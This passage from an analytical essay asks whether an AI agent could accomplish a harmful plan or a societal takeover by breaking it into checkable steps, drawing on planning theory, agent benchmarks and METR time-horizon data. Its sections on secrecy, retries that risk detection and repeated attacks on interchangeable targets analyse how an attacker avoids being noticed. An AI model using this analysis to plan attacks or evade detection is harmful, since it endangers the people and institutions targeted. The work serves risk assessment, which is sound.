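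Jones, in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, objected in 1983 that Owicki and Gries check for interference only at the end, when a failure may expose a wrong assumption underneath much finished work. (Jones (2016), in *Reasoning about Interference (or lack thereof)*, a set of slides, still describes their method as "non compositional".) His own method puts the assumptions into the specification of each part before anyone builds it:

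- A *rely-condition* describes the changes that others may make while this part runs.
- A *guarantee-condition* limits the changes that this part may make.

Two parts can coexist if the guarantee of each implies what the other relies on:

$$G_1 \Rightarrow R_2 \quad\text{and}\quad G_2 \Rightarrow R_1.$$

The patient team could rely on having the lift for 40 minutes in every hour, which gives it exactly the six hours it needs. The equipment team would then have to guarantee to use the lift for no more than 20 minutes an hour. That is enough for only 45 of its 75 trips, so the managers learn weeks in advance that the plan needs another lift or a second night.

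This supports the reply by showing that parts can sometimes be checked separately even when they interact. But the method requires conditions that cover everyone who can interfere, and the road crew that digs up the street between the two buildings has guaranteed nothing. Under Jones's rules, the parts can assume nothing about the outside world beyond what the specification of the whole operation already assumes. If a rely-condition is false, the specification no longer constrains what the part does. In a plan against an opponent, the people with the most influence over the plan's conditions have a strong incentive to break them.

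Jones also found that a proof of coexistence may no longer hold once the design becomes more detailed. He describes two operations on a set, one after the other. If a programmer later stores the set as a list, the second operation may need the list to be in order. Nobody could have stated this condition earlier, since a set has no order. Similarly, the hospital's plan says that the records will travel with the patients. The wards will unpack them by bed number, but this matters only once someone packs them by surname.

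Coordination and timing, which the reply leaves as glue, consist largely of conditions like these. Leslie Lamport independently developed much the same method as Owicki and Gries. In a retrospective note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, he writes that it was a mistake to divide the proof to match the structure of the program's text. He now prefers to write one global invariant, a statement about the whole system that every action keeps true. For the hospital, the invariant might be that every patient is always in a staffed place with the equipment they need. That condition is not on any team's checklist, and no team can confirm it by looking only at its own work.

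### Goals that undo one another

Planning researchers met the same problem in the early 1970s. A planner with two goals would achieve one and then the other. Tate (1974) reports that Gerald Sussman called this a "linear assumption". Both goals must be true at the end, so the planner must protect whichever it achieves first. Tate calls the time a goal must stay true its "holding period".

Sussman's counterexample, now called the Sussman anomaly, needs only three blocks. Block C starts on top of A, and B starts beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and the planner may move one block at a time.

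- If the planner starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. This subgoal passes its check. But B can't go onto C with A on top of it, so the planner has to take A off again.
- If the planner starts with "B on C", it puts B straight onto C, which is still on A. This subgoal passes too. But A is now at the bottom of the pile, and the planner has to take off both other blocks to reach it.

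The solution is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B. Dyer points out in *CS 540 Lecture Notes* that the first and last steps serve one subgoal and the middle step serves the other. A planner that takes the subgoals one at a time can still reach the goal by undoing its own work. In the lecture notes *Blocks World*, the resulting plan has ten operations, or six once the wasted ones are removed. The planner couldn't recover this way if a step it needed to undo were irreversible.

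The hospital's intensive-care unit has the same structure. It has twelve patients who need ventilators and twelve ventilators. If the equipment team moves all the ventilators first, the patients left behind can't breathe. If the patients go first, they arrive on a ward without ventilators. The hospital has to interleave the two subgoals, moving each patient together with a ventilator.

In 1987 Richard Korf called subgoals *serialisable* if a planner can achieve them one by one, in some order, without ever undoing an earlier one. The three blocks qualify with "B on C" first, but only if the planner moves C to the table beforehand, which that subgoal doesn't require. The check for "B on C" can therefore pass whether the planner is able to finish from there or has to start again. Similarly, *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a robot may recover a dropped object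 but hold it at an angle that prevents it from putting the object in place later.

*Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* defines a stronger property, *trivial* serialisability. Two subgoals have it, for a given kind of plan, if every plan for one of them can be extended to a plan for both. This is roughly what the third premise requires, since any result that passed its own check could then be extended into a working plan.

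Some problems are at the other extreme. Korf (1985) observed that every known method for solving the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube has to break up parts that are already solved, so none of these methods could be used if solved parts had to stay solved.

Researchers kept dividing goals. Tate (1975) points out that assuming that goals are independent can drastically reduce the search for a plan. His program INTERPLAN kept that assumption until it detected an interaction, then reconsidered the structure of the goals. Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, left the order of the steps open as long as possible. The planners in Dyer's notes protect a condition from when one step supplies it until another step has used it. A step that would destroy the condition has to come before or after that interval. For example, someone laying a table has to put the glasses on after the tablecloth, because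 the tablecloth needs a clear surface.

Language models seem to have had trouble with interactions between subgoals. Kambhampati and colleagues found that early claims about the models' planning ability often came from tasks where these interactions didn't matter, or where a person corrected the models. Conflicts in a wedding plan, for example, can go unnoticed if nobody carries it out. GPT-4 and earlier models produced executable plans more often when the researchers removed the interactions. Models have mostly overcome this problem, and an agent today can probably handle many of the interactions that someone has described to it. This strengthens the reply a good deal, but only for interactions included in the description.

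### Systems whose parts hardly interact

The strongest support for the third premise comes from systems in which the parts barely affect one another. In 1962, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, called such systems *nearly decomposable*. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their combined effect.

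Simon illustrated the benefit of stable parts with two watchmakers whose customers often interrupt them by phone. One builds each watch as a single assembly of a thousand pieces, which falls apart if he puts it down unfinished. The other builds small assemblies of about ten pieces that hold together, so he loses little work when the phone rings. An agent that can finish a piece of software, check it and put it aside is like the second watchmaker.

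There is some evidence that many planning problems are of this kind. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner show that many standard test domains are provably easy when the goal is a single condition. For goals with several conditions, they use a simple search procedure to order the conditions and achieve them one at a time. However, people wrote these domains as tests and included every rule.

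A hospital is nearly decomposable on an ordinary day. The eye clinic can run an hour late without anyone in the maternity ward noticing, although both depend on the same budget over a year. On the night of the move, the plan couples the same departments because they all need the same lift, corridors and porters within nine hours. How well a system divides therefore depends on what is happening to it, and a plan that must do many things quickly or at once tends to make the parts interact more.

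The small assemblies also stay together because nobody is trying to take them apart. Working software on an agent's own machine is stable in the same way, but the agent may lose access to someone else's computer if the owner changes a password for reasons unrelated to the plan. The third premise is therefore more plausible for the parts an agent controls than for parts that depend on other people's property.

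### Conditions that nobody can list

All these methods start from a list of each step's conditions and effects. Two old problems in AI concern whether anyone can complete such a list.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the *frame problem* in 1969. A description of an action says what the action changes, but a planner also needs to know what stays the same, which is nearly everything. The planning language PDDL avoids the problem by assuming that an action changes only what its listed effects mention. This assumption always holds inside a PDDL file, but it can fail in a real hospital. The task "disconnect the old telephone exchange" has one listed effect, but it may also disable the pagers that summon doctors to a cardiac arrest, if they run through the exchange.

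McCarthy later described the *qualification problem*, which is that the list of conditions an action needs in order to work can always be extended. For example, turning the key starts a car only if there is fuel in the tank, the battery is charged, and nobody has put a potato in the exhaust pipe. PDDL again uses a convention, which is that an action works whenever its listed conditions hold. This is why VAL accepted the delivery from Paris to London during a strike.

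Pollock, a philosopher who worked on planning by autonomous agents, connects this with interference between plans. A planner that combines separate plans for separate goals has to find every threat that one plan poses to another. He argues that the best-known solutions work only if the planner can compute those threats, which an agent in a complex environment may not be able to do.

A plan with unlisted conditions may still succeed. Hospitals manage to move because their managers leave spare time, assume that most things will be normal, and put someone in charge who can stop everything. The theories of composition describe when success is *guaranteed*, but an agent with a harmful plan may accept a fair chance of success. Without that guarantee, the third premise becomes an empirical claim about how often the unlisted conditions happen to hold.

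That chance is part of $P(W \mid C)$, the probability that the plan works given that every checkable step is right. Suppose a plan depends on ten unchecked conditions, each with an independent 98 per cent chance of holding. The chance that all ten hold is about 82 per cent. With 40 such conditions, it is about 45 per cent. Real conditions are seldom independent, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they suggest why the premise could be reasonable for a short plan that depends on few conditions in the world and quite wrong for a long one, even if the individual steps were equally reliable in both.

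### Checking a plan when facts are missing

More computing power may not make up for an incomplete picture of the world. Results on the difficulty of planning show that the work grows quickly.

If the world is fully known and every action has a certain effect, a checker such as VAL goes through the plan once, so a plan with twice as many steps takes about twice the work to check. Finding a plan is much harder. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even when the description consists only of a fixed list of true-or-false facts. This makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but, as far as anyone knows, not in a reasonable amount of time. *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* (Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, 1995) shows that a computer can always decide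 whether a plan exists if there are finitely many objects and no way to construct new ones. If actions can refer to an unlimited supply of objects, no procedure can decide this in every case.

So far the comparison favours the reply, since checking a plan is far easier than finding one. But this changes when some facts are unknown. With 30 unknown facts, each true or false, the world could start in more than a billion states, and a fixed plan has to work from all of them. A checker doesn't always have to go through them one at a time, but no known method is fast in every case.

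If the agent can observe some facts along the way, its plan becomes a tree with a branch for each possible observation. Twenty yes-or-no observations can produce more than a million branches. In 2004 Jussi Rintanen proved that deciding whether a successful plan exists under partial observation can take doubly exponential time, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed that when effects are probabilistic and a plan may be any length, no algorithm can always decide whether some plan reaches the goal with a required probability.

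These are worst-case results, so they don't show that any particular project is hard. People plan under uncertainty every day by ignoring most of the branches. The more serious limitation, for both the sceptic and the defender, is that every result in this series assumes a list of possible facts. If the pagers aren't in the managers' model, no amount of computing on the 30 facts they know they don't know will reveal the problem.

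### Who chooses the steps

The hospital's managers could have each ward move its own patients, equipment and records. This keeps each ventilator with its patient but sends a dozen teams to the same lift. Or they could have one team move all the patients and another move all the equipment, which makes the lift easier to schedule but separates the patients from their ventilators. Every task can pass its check under either arrangement, so the checks don't show which is better.

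The division may also leave something out. If each ward moves its own things and the blood bank doesn't belong to a ward, nobody moves the blood. No test fails, because nobody wrote one for a task that wasn't on the list.

The reply's first premise is that the dangerous goal divides into steps. These steps have to be checkable, cover the whole goal, and not interfere with each other too much. Choosing such a division is another step that needs checking. The natural way to check it is to work out how the steps will interact, which requires the kind of model that the reply was meant to do without.

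Even in a finite and fully described world, this can be difficult. Roughly, a problem is *serially decomposable* if its variables can be ordered so that an action's effect on each one depends only on that variable and those before it. A solver can then deal with the variables one after another. According to *Complexity Results for Serial Decomposability*, deciding whether a finite problem has this property is PSPACE-complete. In the worst case, then, confirming that a problem divides in this way is as hard as deciding whether a plan exists in Bylander's setting.

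The defender's best answer is that agents seldom need to invent a way to divide a project into tasks. Other hospitals have moved, and their task lists record what went wrong the last time. Language models have read many such lists, and Kambhampati and colleagues, who doubted that models could plan, thought they were good at supplying this kind of general knowledge. Using the same division many times in effect tests whether its steps work together, which checking each step alone cannot do. The first premise is therefore fairly strong for familiar kinds of project, including some bounded attacks, but much weaker for a takeover of society, which has no established task list.

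### The same limits for proofs of safety

Some researchers hope to prove, before an AI system acts, that it will not cause a catastrophe. Such proofs, like plans, depend on a description of the open world. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a 2022 draft by David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, outlines one such scheme. People would use AI systems to build a formal model of the world and to state in its terms what must not happen. A checking program would then establish how well a proposed course of action performs relative to that model, and untrusted AI could speed up the checker without affecting its correctness. Dalrymple has since called the draft largely outdated. In 2024 he and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, generalised the approach as "guaranteed safe AI", which has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

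The arrangement resembles the planning tests, where the PDDL file serves as the world model and VAL as the verifier. Its proofs likewise don't cover anything the model leaves out. Andrew Dickson made a similar objection on LessWrong in 2024, arguing that formal proofs are about symbols, and that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world would require complete models and data about the world's present state, which people lack.

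Defenders of the approach can reply that the guarantee was always relative to a model, and that the model can be made deliberately cautious. Davidad's draft uses a large set of possible descriptions of the world rather than a single best one, and the proof has to hold for all of them. This covers a good deal of uncertainty about known quantities, but it covers an unlisted condition only if one of the descriptions includes that condition or something with the same effect.

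If the lack of a complete world model is a reason to dismiss these proofs, it is also a reason to doubt that an attacker's checked steps will fit together. Likewise, if it is expected to stop every attacker, it should also be expected to cause problems for a safety proof. But an attack and a safety proof need different things from the model. An attacker may accept a 45 per cent chance of success, whereas a 45 per cent chance of safety is no guarantee, and a capable AI system might search for the conditions that the proof left out.

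On the other hand, people who want to prove a system safe can choose an easier problem. They can restrict the system to a narrow task with few outside connections, so that fewer conditions matter, and they can decline to run it if the proof fails. Davidad expected that if one of his assumptions was wrong, the error would be discovered before deployment and produce "a flop rather than a catastrophe". An attacker can simplify its own software in the same way, but it can do much less to simplify its target.

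## What retries and feedback can replace, and what they cannot

An agent that can repeat a failed step, or notice a problem and change course, doesn't have to get a plan right the first time. The reply's fourth premise is that this ability, along with help from other people, makes up for whatever the checks leave uncertain. (Help from other people raises different problems.) Retries help with steps the agent can check, but how much they help the whole plan depends on the steps it can't check.

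### Twenty checkable steps and five uncheckable ones

Suppose a plan has 25 steps, all of which must succeed. Twenty are checkable, and the agent gets each of these right 90 per cent of the time. Nobody can check the other five in advance, because they depend on things like a stranger's reaction or the right moment to act. Each of these works 70 per cent of the time. All the outcomes are independent.

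If the agent tries every step once, without any checks, the plan succeeds with probability

$$0.9^{20} \times 0.7^{5} \approx 0.122 \times 0.168 \approx 0.020,$$

or 2.0 per cent. Now give the agent a perfect check and up to three tries at each checkable step. It fails at a step only if it gets it wrong three times in a row, which has a probability of $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand. It gets through all 20 steps 98 per cent of the time, and the plan succeeds 16.5 per cent of the time.

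Retries have made success eight times as likely, but they can't raise it much further. Even if all 20 checkable steps were certain to succeed, the plan would work only $0.7^5 = 16.8$ per cent of the time. In the earlier notation, retries raise $P(C)$ from 12 to 98 per cent and leave $P(W \mid C)$ at 16.8 per cent.

| Version of the plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One try per step, no checks | 2.0% |
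| Perfect checks, three tries per checkable step | 16.5% |
| The same, but the check accepts 5% of bad results | 14.8% |
| Perfect checks, but each failed try has a 2% chance of being noticed, which ends the plan | 15.8% |
| Both of these flaws | 14.2% |
| Perfect checks, unlimited tries, nobody notices | 16.8% |
| Perfect checks, three tries, uncheckable steps at 80% instead of 70% | 32.1% |

The flawed check does more damage than a 5 per cent error rate might suggest, because it has 20 opportunities to accept a bad result during the plan. Even unlimited tries raise the chance of success only from 14.8 to 15.0 per cent.

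The risk of being noticed matters little here because the agent fails only about twice in the whole plan. It matters far more on difficult steps, which need the most retries. An agent that succeeds on one try in ten will fail nine times, on average, before it succeeds. If each failure carries a 2 per cent risk of being noticed, the agent has about an 85 per cent chance of getting past one such step unnoticed, and a 44 per cent chance of getting past five.

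Raising the success rate of the uncheckable steps from 70 to 80 per cent nearly doubles the overall chance of success, the largest gain in the table. No improvement to the checks could do this. An attacker in this position would therefore gain more from slightly better judgement about people and timing than from perfect tools.

All these figures are invented. A plan with a single uncheckable step at 90 per cent would have a ceiling of 90 per cent, and the reply would be nearly right about that plan. The example shows what sets the ceiling, but not how high it is for any real plan.

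### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the best demonstration of how much repetition can achieve. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks this takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, models had to write out the whole solution at once. They usually succeeded with five or six disks and almost always failed with more. This is unsurprising, since a model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves will make about a thousand in a million.

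Meyerson and colleagues changed the procedure in three ways:

1. They split the task into the smallest possible steps. Each call to the model asks for one move and the arrangement of disks that results from it.
2. The model answers each step several times. The program accepts an answer once it has $k$ more votes than any other.
3. The program throws away answers that are unusually long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs that the model had become confused.

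The number of votes needed follows from a formula. Let $p$ be the chance that a single answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers are identical and so compete as one. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

The chance of getting all $s$ steps right is this number raised to the power $s$. If the whole task is to succeed with at least probability $t$, the smallest sufficient lead is

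$$k_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(t^{-1/s} - 1\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Because $k_{\min}$ grows only with the logarithm of $s$, length matters surprisingly little. For a 95 per cent chance of success with a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, a thousand steps need a lead of three votes and a million steps need four. Accuracy matters much more. At a million steps, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time needs a lead of eight, and at 60 per cent it needs 42. At 50 per cent no lead is enough, because the wrong answer is as likely to win as the right one.

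The researchers chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model that does not reason at length before answering, and required a lead of three votes. The model completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

This is strong evidence that long chains of steps are not a barrier in themselves. The result is also stronger than the reply needs, because no verifier checked the moves; the system relied on agreement between the model's own answers instead. Voting can deal with uncheckable steps only when no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If an agent asks itself a hundred times how a stranger will respond to a message, it may make the same wrong guess nearly every time, and a vote will select that guess.

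The model also received a lot of help in advance. The prompt gave it the strategy for solving the puzzle and the position of every disk, and the researchers had decided what counted as a step. Meyerson and colleagues call this a test of execution rather than of the insight needed to find a strategy. They also describe an early experiment in which agents divided the work themselves and voted on the best division. They call the results promising, but the task was multiplying large numbers, and good ways to divide that work are well known.

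Retrying after a wrong answer in the experiment also took only computing time, because no disk moved until a vote had ended. Nobody else was moving the disks, and a failed attempt would not have bothered anyone who saw it.

### Steps that fail again and again

The 25-step example assumes that every checkable step has the same 90 per cent chance of success. An average of 90 per cent could also describe an agent that always gets 18 of the 20 checkable steps right and never gets the other two. Retries would not help that agent.

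Meyerson and colleagues saw a mild case of this. Almost every move in their puzzle was settled within a few votes, but one took 18 rounds for no obvious reason. They warn that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can ruin a long task.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle where this is normal. In Checkers Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers sit at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and the player has to swap the colours by sliding and jumping. The solution takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves, far fewer than the million in the Hanoi experiment. The prompt again contained the best strategy. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the model saw each move in isolation, when it also voted with a lead of three, and when it used the researchers' method, LEAD.

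| Model and puzzle | Moves | Isolated steps | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, $n=11$ | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini, $n=12$ | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini, $n=13$ | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2, $n=15$ | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, $n=16$ | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |

GPT-5.2 never solved the 255-move puzzle with voting but nearly always solved the 288-move one, so length can't explain the failures. The models were almost perfect on most moves, and the errors were concentrated in a few hard steps. When copying a long block of checkers of one colour, the models tended to leave one out or add one. On the hardest steps, more than half of the answers were wrong in the same way, so extra votes made the wrong answer more likely to win. The next step then started from a false arrangement, and the model couldn't detect the mistake because it was given no history.

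LEAD first collects several independent answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the present position and the one before it. The program discards predictions that contradict moves it has already accepted, then chooses the next move by a vote among the rest. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move in the 255-move puzzle right only half the time when it started there, but every time when its predictions started two moves earlier. With o4-mini on the 195-move puzzle, LEAD used more than four times as much text as voting alone.

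This result is weaker evidence against the reply than it may seem, because a sound verifier would have solved the problem. An agent that is right one time in five will produce an acceptable answer after about five tries, and the verifier would accept it even if the four wrong answers all agreed, whereas a vote would pick the wrong answer. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models had trouble with largely different steps, so an agent that can consult several models may get past a step that one of them gets wrong.

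But LEAD recovers from errors by predicting the effects of several moves in a row, which requires the function $f$ from the start of this discussion. The objection claims agents lack this function. In a puzzle, the rules in the prompt define it. When a step depends on how people react, an agent can still imagine eight moves ahead, but its predictions may contain the same misunderstanding as its first guess.

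### When agents ignore feedback

Unlike agents solving puzzles, agents working on real computers encounter surprises such as error messages, slow pages and changed files. This feedback should help them recover. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 records of agents working with websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They lengthened tasks in a controlled way, by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together, and observed where agents began to fail.

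Agents coped fairly well with the first few additions, and then their success dropped sharply. The drop came after very few additions on websites, and later on operating systems and databases. A language model sorted the failures into types, and a large share of them came from bad plans, forgotten instructions and limited memory. Bad plans were especially harmful because they tended to come early, and everything afterwards depended on them.

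In some of the cases, the agent failed to use feedback it had. In one, an agent's command failed because the agent lacked permission. The agent overlooked the error and continued with commands that relied on the change it thought it had made. In another, an agent moving a database to a new system deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data. When the move failed, nothing remained to restore. The problem was the order of the steps, since a careful person would have kept the backup until the move was complete.

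These results probably understate what agents can do now, because the main tests used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, which developers have since surpassed. The researchers also compared the automatic classification with human judgement on only 40 failures. A reading of 63 failed runs in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) suggested that models had already become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. However, agents still seemed to struggle where feedback was unclear or where they had to look for information. Error messages are among the clearest forms of feedback, while a person who has become suspicious may give none.

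### Time horizons and recovery from mistakes

METR's time horizons are indirect evidence of how well agents recover. As well as the usual 50 per cent horizon, METR estimates an 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times out of five.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a very simple model of how they are related. In Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has got. Success then declines with the length of the task in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

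$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50 per cent horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also fixes the ratio of the horizons:

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

We would expect this pattern if long tasks were sequences of smaller ones and failing any one of them failed the whole task. Ord took the fit with METR's early data as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success declined more slowly as tasks got longer, perhaps because they went back and corrected their mistakes, though differences in ability between the people tested could produce the same curve.

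METR's measured 80 per cent horizons are shorter than a constant failure rate predicts. Across the models in its 2025 paper, they were four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizons, instead of the predicted three times or so. METR's later estimates for two stronger models show the same gap.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon with a constant failure rate | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
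| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original task suite) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

Opus 4.5 completed about half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but failed about one in five of those that take half an hour. A plan made of 25 such half-hour tasks, with independent outcomes and no retries, would succeed 0.4 per cent of the time. An agent's best performances are therefore a poor guide to how reliably it will do the ordinary parts of a plan.

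The reason for the shortfall is disputed. In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton let the rate change during a task and found that it fell for every model, which would mean agents are most likely to fail early. Ord was puzzled that Opus 4.5 didn't stand out in this analysis despite its unusually large gap, and suspected noise in the data.

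Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replied that such curves can't show this, because METR's tasks differ in difficulty even when they take people the same time. Suppose half of all one-hour tasks suit an agent well and half suit it badly. It will fail unsuitable tasks of almost any length and succeed at suitable ones that are quite long, so the curve for all tasks together will flatten out even if its failure rate never changes within any task. When a model's 80 per cent horizon is less than a quarter as long as its 50 per cent horizon, as is true of Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the type of curve METR fits is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task.

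Retries help less if Zhao's explanation is right than if Ord's is. A second attempt at a task would often succeed if the agent's failures were random slips, but will usually fail if the task doesn't suit the agent. Repeated runs of the same task support the latter explanation. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which an agent's runs on a given task all had the same result in 83 per cent of cases, whereas independent runs would have agreed in about 60 per cent. The 25-step example assumes independent tries, so it probably overstates how much retries help. We can't tell from these data by how much, because many of the unanimous results were successes and a task in METR's suite is much larger than a single step in a plan.

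Zhao also used repeated runs to test whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at one task should be as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, succeeding twice was more likely. This is evidence against a rate that falls during a task, and suggests that doubling a task's length adds more difficulty than repeating the task would. But the result depends on several assumptions that the data can't test, and it disappears in METR's newer data if one uses only tasks that METR timed people doing. How often agents recover from mistakes remains uncertain.

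### Replanning and dead ends

An agent that can't predict what will happen can also plan as if it could, follow the plan until something unexpected happens, and then plan again. FF-Replan, a planner that Yoon, Fern and Givan described in 2007, works this way. In its simplest version, it assumes that every action will have its most likely result and gives the simplified problem to a fast conventional planner. If an action turns out differently, FF-Replan makes a new plan from its current state. It won the 2004 international competition for planning under uncertainty, although it ignored the uncertainty that its rivals took into account.

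FF-Replan supports the reply. It didn't need a plan that would work in every possible future, because it dealt only with the future that occurred. People cope with much of the open world in the same way. A delivery driver doesn't need to predict every closed road, since a detour adds only a few minutes.

In the same year, Little and Thiébaux showed when the method fails. They pointed out that many of the competition's problems were easy for a replanner, and constructed small ones that weren't. In one, a person is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. The person can call for help, which is certain to work but takes an extra step, or climb down alone, which is quicker but may end in a fatal fall. A planner that considers only the most likely result will choose to climb because it ignores the chance of a fall, and replanning can't help after a fatal one.

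A *dead end* is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. Replanning can make up for poor foresight only while the agent stays out of dead ends, and avoiding them takes foresight. The agent has to recognise, before it acts, that one possible result is much worse than the others.

An agent can sometimes still reach its goal after an irreversible step goes wrong. If it sends the wrong message to a supplier, it can't take the message back, but it may be able to use another supplier. The danger of an irreversible step depends on how many ways forward are left if it fails. An agent can keep more of them open by practising on a copy and by leaving irreversible steps until everything else is ready, as the agent with the database should have done. It can also choose a slower route that leaves room for mistakes. Current agents can probably learn these habits, which would remove many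 dead ends from a plan.

If a plan has an irreversible step with no alternative, the agent has to get it right the first time. A 50 or even 80 per cent chance of success is not very useful for such a step, and the evidence about higher reliability is poor. On Ord's original model, the 99 per cent horizon is about one seventieth of the 50 per cent horizon. That would be roughly four minutes for Opus 4.5, and its 80 per cent horizon is shorter than the model predicts, which suggests that the true figure is lower still. Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99 per cent horizons that differ by a factor of 20, so nobody can currently say with much confidence how long a step an agent could reliably complete on the first attempt.

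### Secrecy

Secrecy is an unusual condition of a plan because the agent can lose it at any step and can rarely get it back. After a failed attempt, the agent may be able to try the step again a minute later, but the attempt may still have left a trace that somebody finds. In the 25-step example, the chance of being noticed was 2 per cent. Each retry improves the chance of completing one step but also risks the secrecy that all the later steps need.

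Likewise, the host of the surprise party can call again if a guest doesn't answer, but every call gives the guest of honour another chance to overhear. A host who calls 40 people three times each takes a much greater risk than one who calls each of them once, even though no single call is a mistake.

Loss of secrecy is also a dead end that the agent may not notice. FF-Replan makes a new plan when it observes something unexpected. But a guest of honour who has overheard may act surprised, and a company that has discovered an intruder may keep quiet while it investigates. The agent then gets the same feedback as if all were well, so its checks keep passing and it has no reason to replan, even though its plan has already failed.

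For some goals, an attacker can get around this by retrying the whole plan. If the aim is to steal money from any one of a thousand companies, failing at one may not matter. With a 16.5 per cent chance at each company, an attacker who tries five has a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. This makes the fourth premise considerably stronger for bounded attacks on interchangeable targets. The attempts are probably not independent, though, because a company that detects one can warn others, and a flaw in the plan will probably cause the same failure everywhere. A takeover has no second target, so the attacker would have to surprise the same society that discovered the first attempt.

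### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some people distrust arguments that divide an event into stages and multiply the stages' probabilities, as the 25-step example does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, calls the usual misuse of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and concluded that Trump was very unlikely to win it.

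*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes and replies to Yudkowsky's three complaints about how people estimate an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. First, they use each stage's probability as it looks today, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have already succeeded. Second, they forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage. Third, they tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make any event look nearly impossible.

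Each complaint applies to the 25-step example. Suppose nobody knows how good the agent is at dealing with people. There is an even chance that it is skilled, with a 95 per cent chance at each uncheckable step, or clumsy, with a 45 per cent chance. The average is still 70 per cent. But the chance that all five steps work is now

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.95^5 + 0.45^5\right) \approx 0.40,$$

more than twice the 16.8 per cent in the original example. An agent that has succeeded at the first four is almost certainly skilled, so its chance at the fifth is 93 per cent.

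Alternatives matter even more. If the agent has a second, independent way to achieve each uncheckable step, also with a 70 per cent chance of success, and can still try it if the first fails, the ceiling rises to 62 per cent. The number of steps is also arbitrary, and a sceptic could get a ceiling of 3 per cent by listing ten uncheckable steps at 70 per cent each.

jefftk had been one of Yudkowsky's targets, for a calculation of the chance that doctors of the future will revive people who have themselves frozen after death. He accepts that these mistakes are common but denies having made most of them. His probabilities were conditional on the earlier stages, he saw no serious alternative route to revival, and he had wanted the answer to come out higher. He grants that it's hard to imagine fully how one's beliefs would change after a series of surprising successes. But he thinks that dividing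 an event into stages usually improves a forecast, because the alternative is to guess the whole thing at once. Businesses estimate in this way how many visitors to a website will end up buying something, and they do reasonably well.

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is sound when each is conditional on the earlier stages, as in $P(W) = P(C) \cdot P(W \mid C)$. Even if the stages aren't independent, the plan can't be likelier to work than $P(W \mid C)$. Yudkowsky's complaints are about how people estimate that number, and they are a good reason to ignore anyone who claims to know that it is 17 per cent. They are an equally good reason to distrust a long list of alternative routes, since someone who wants a plan to look feasible can always add another.

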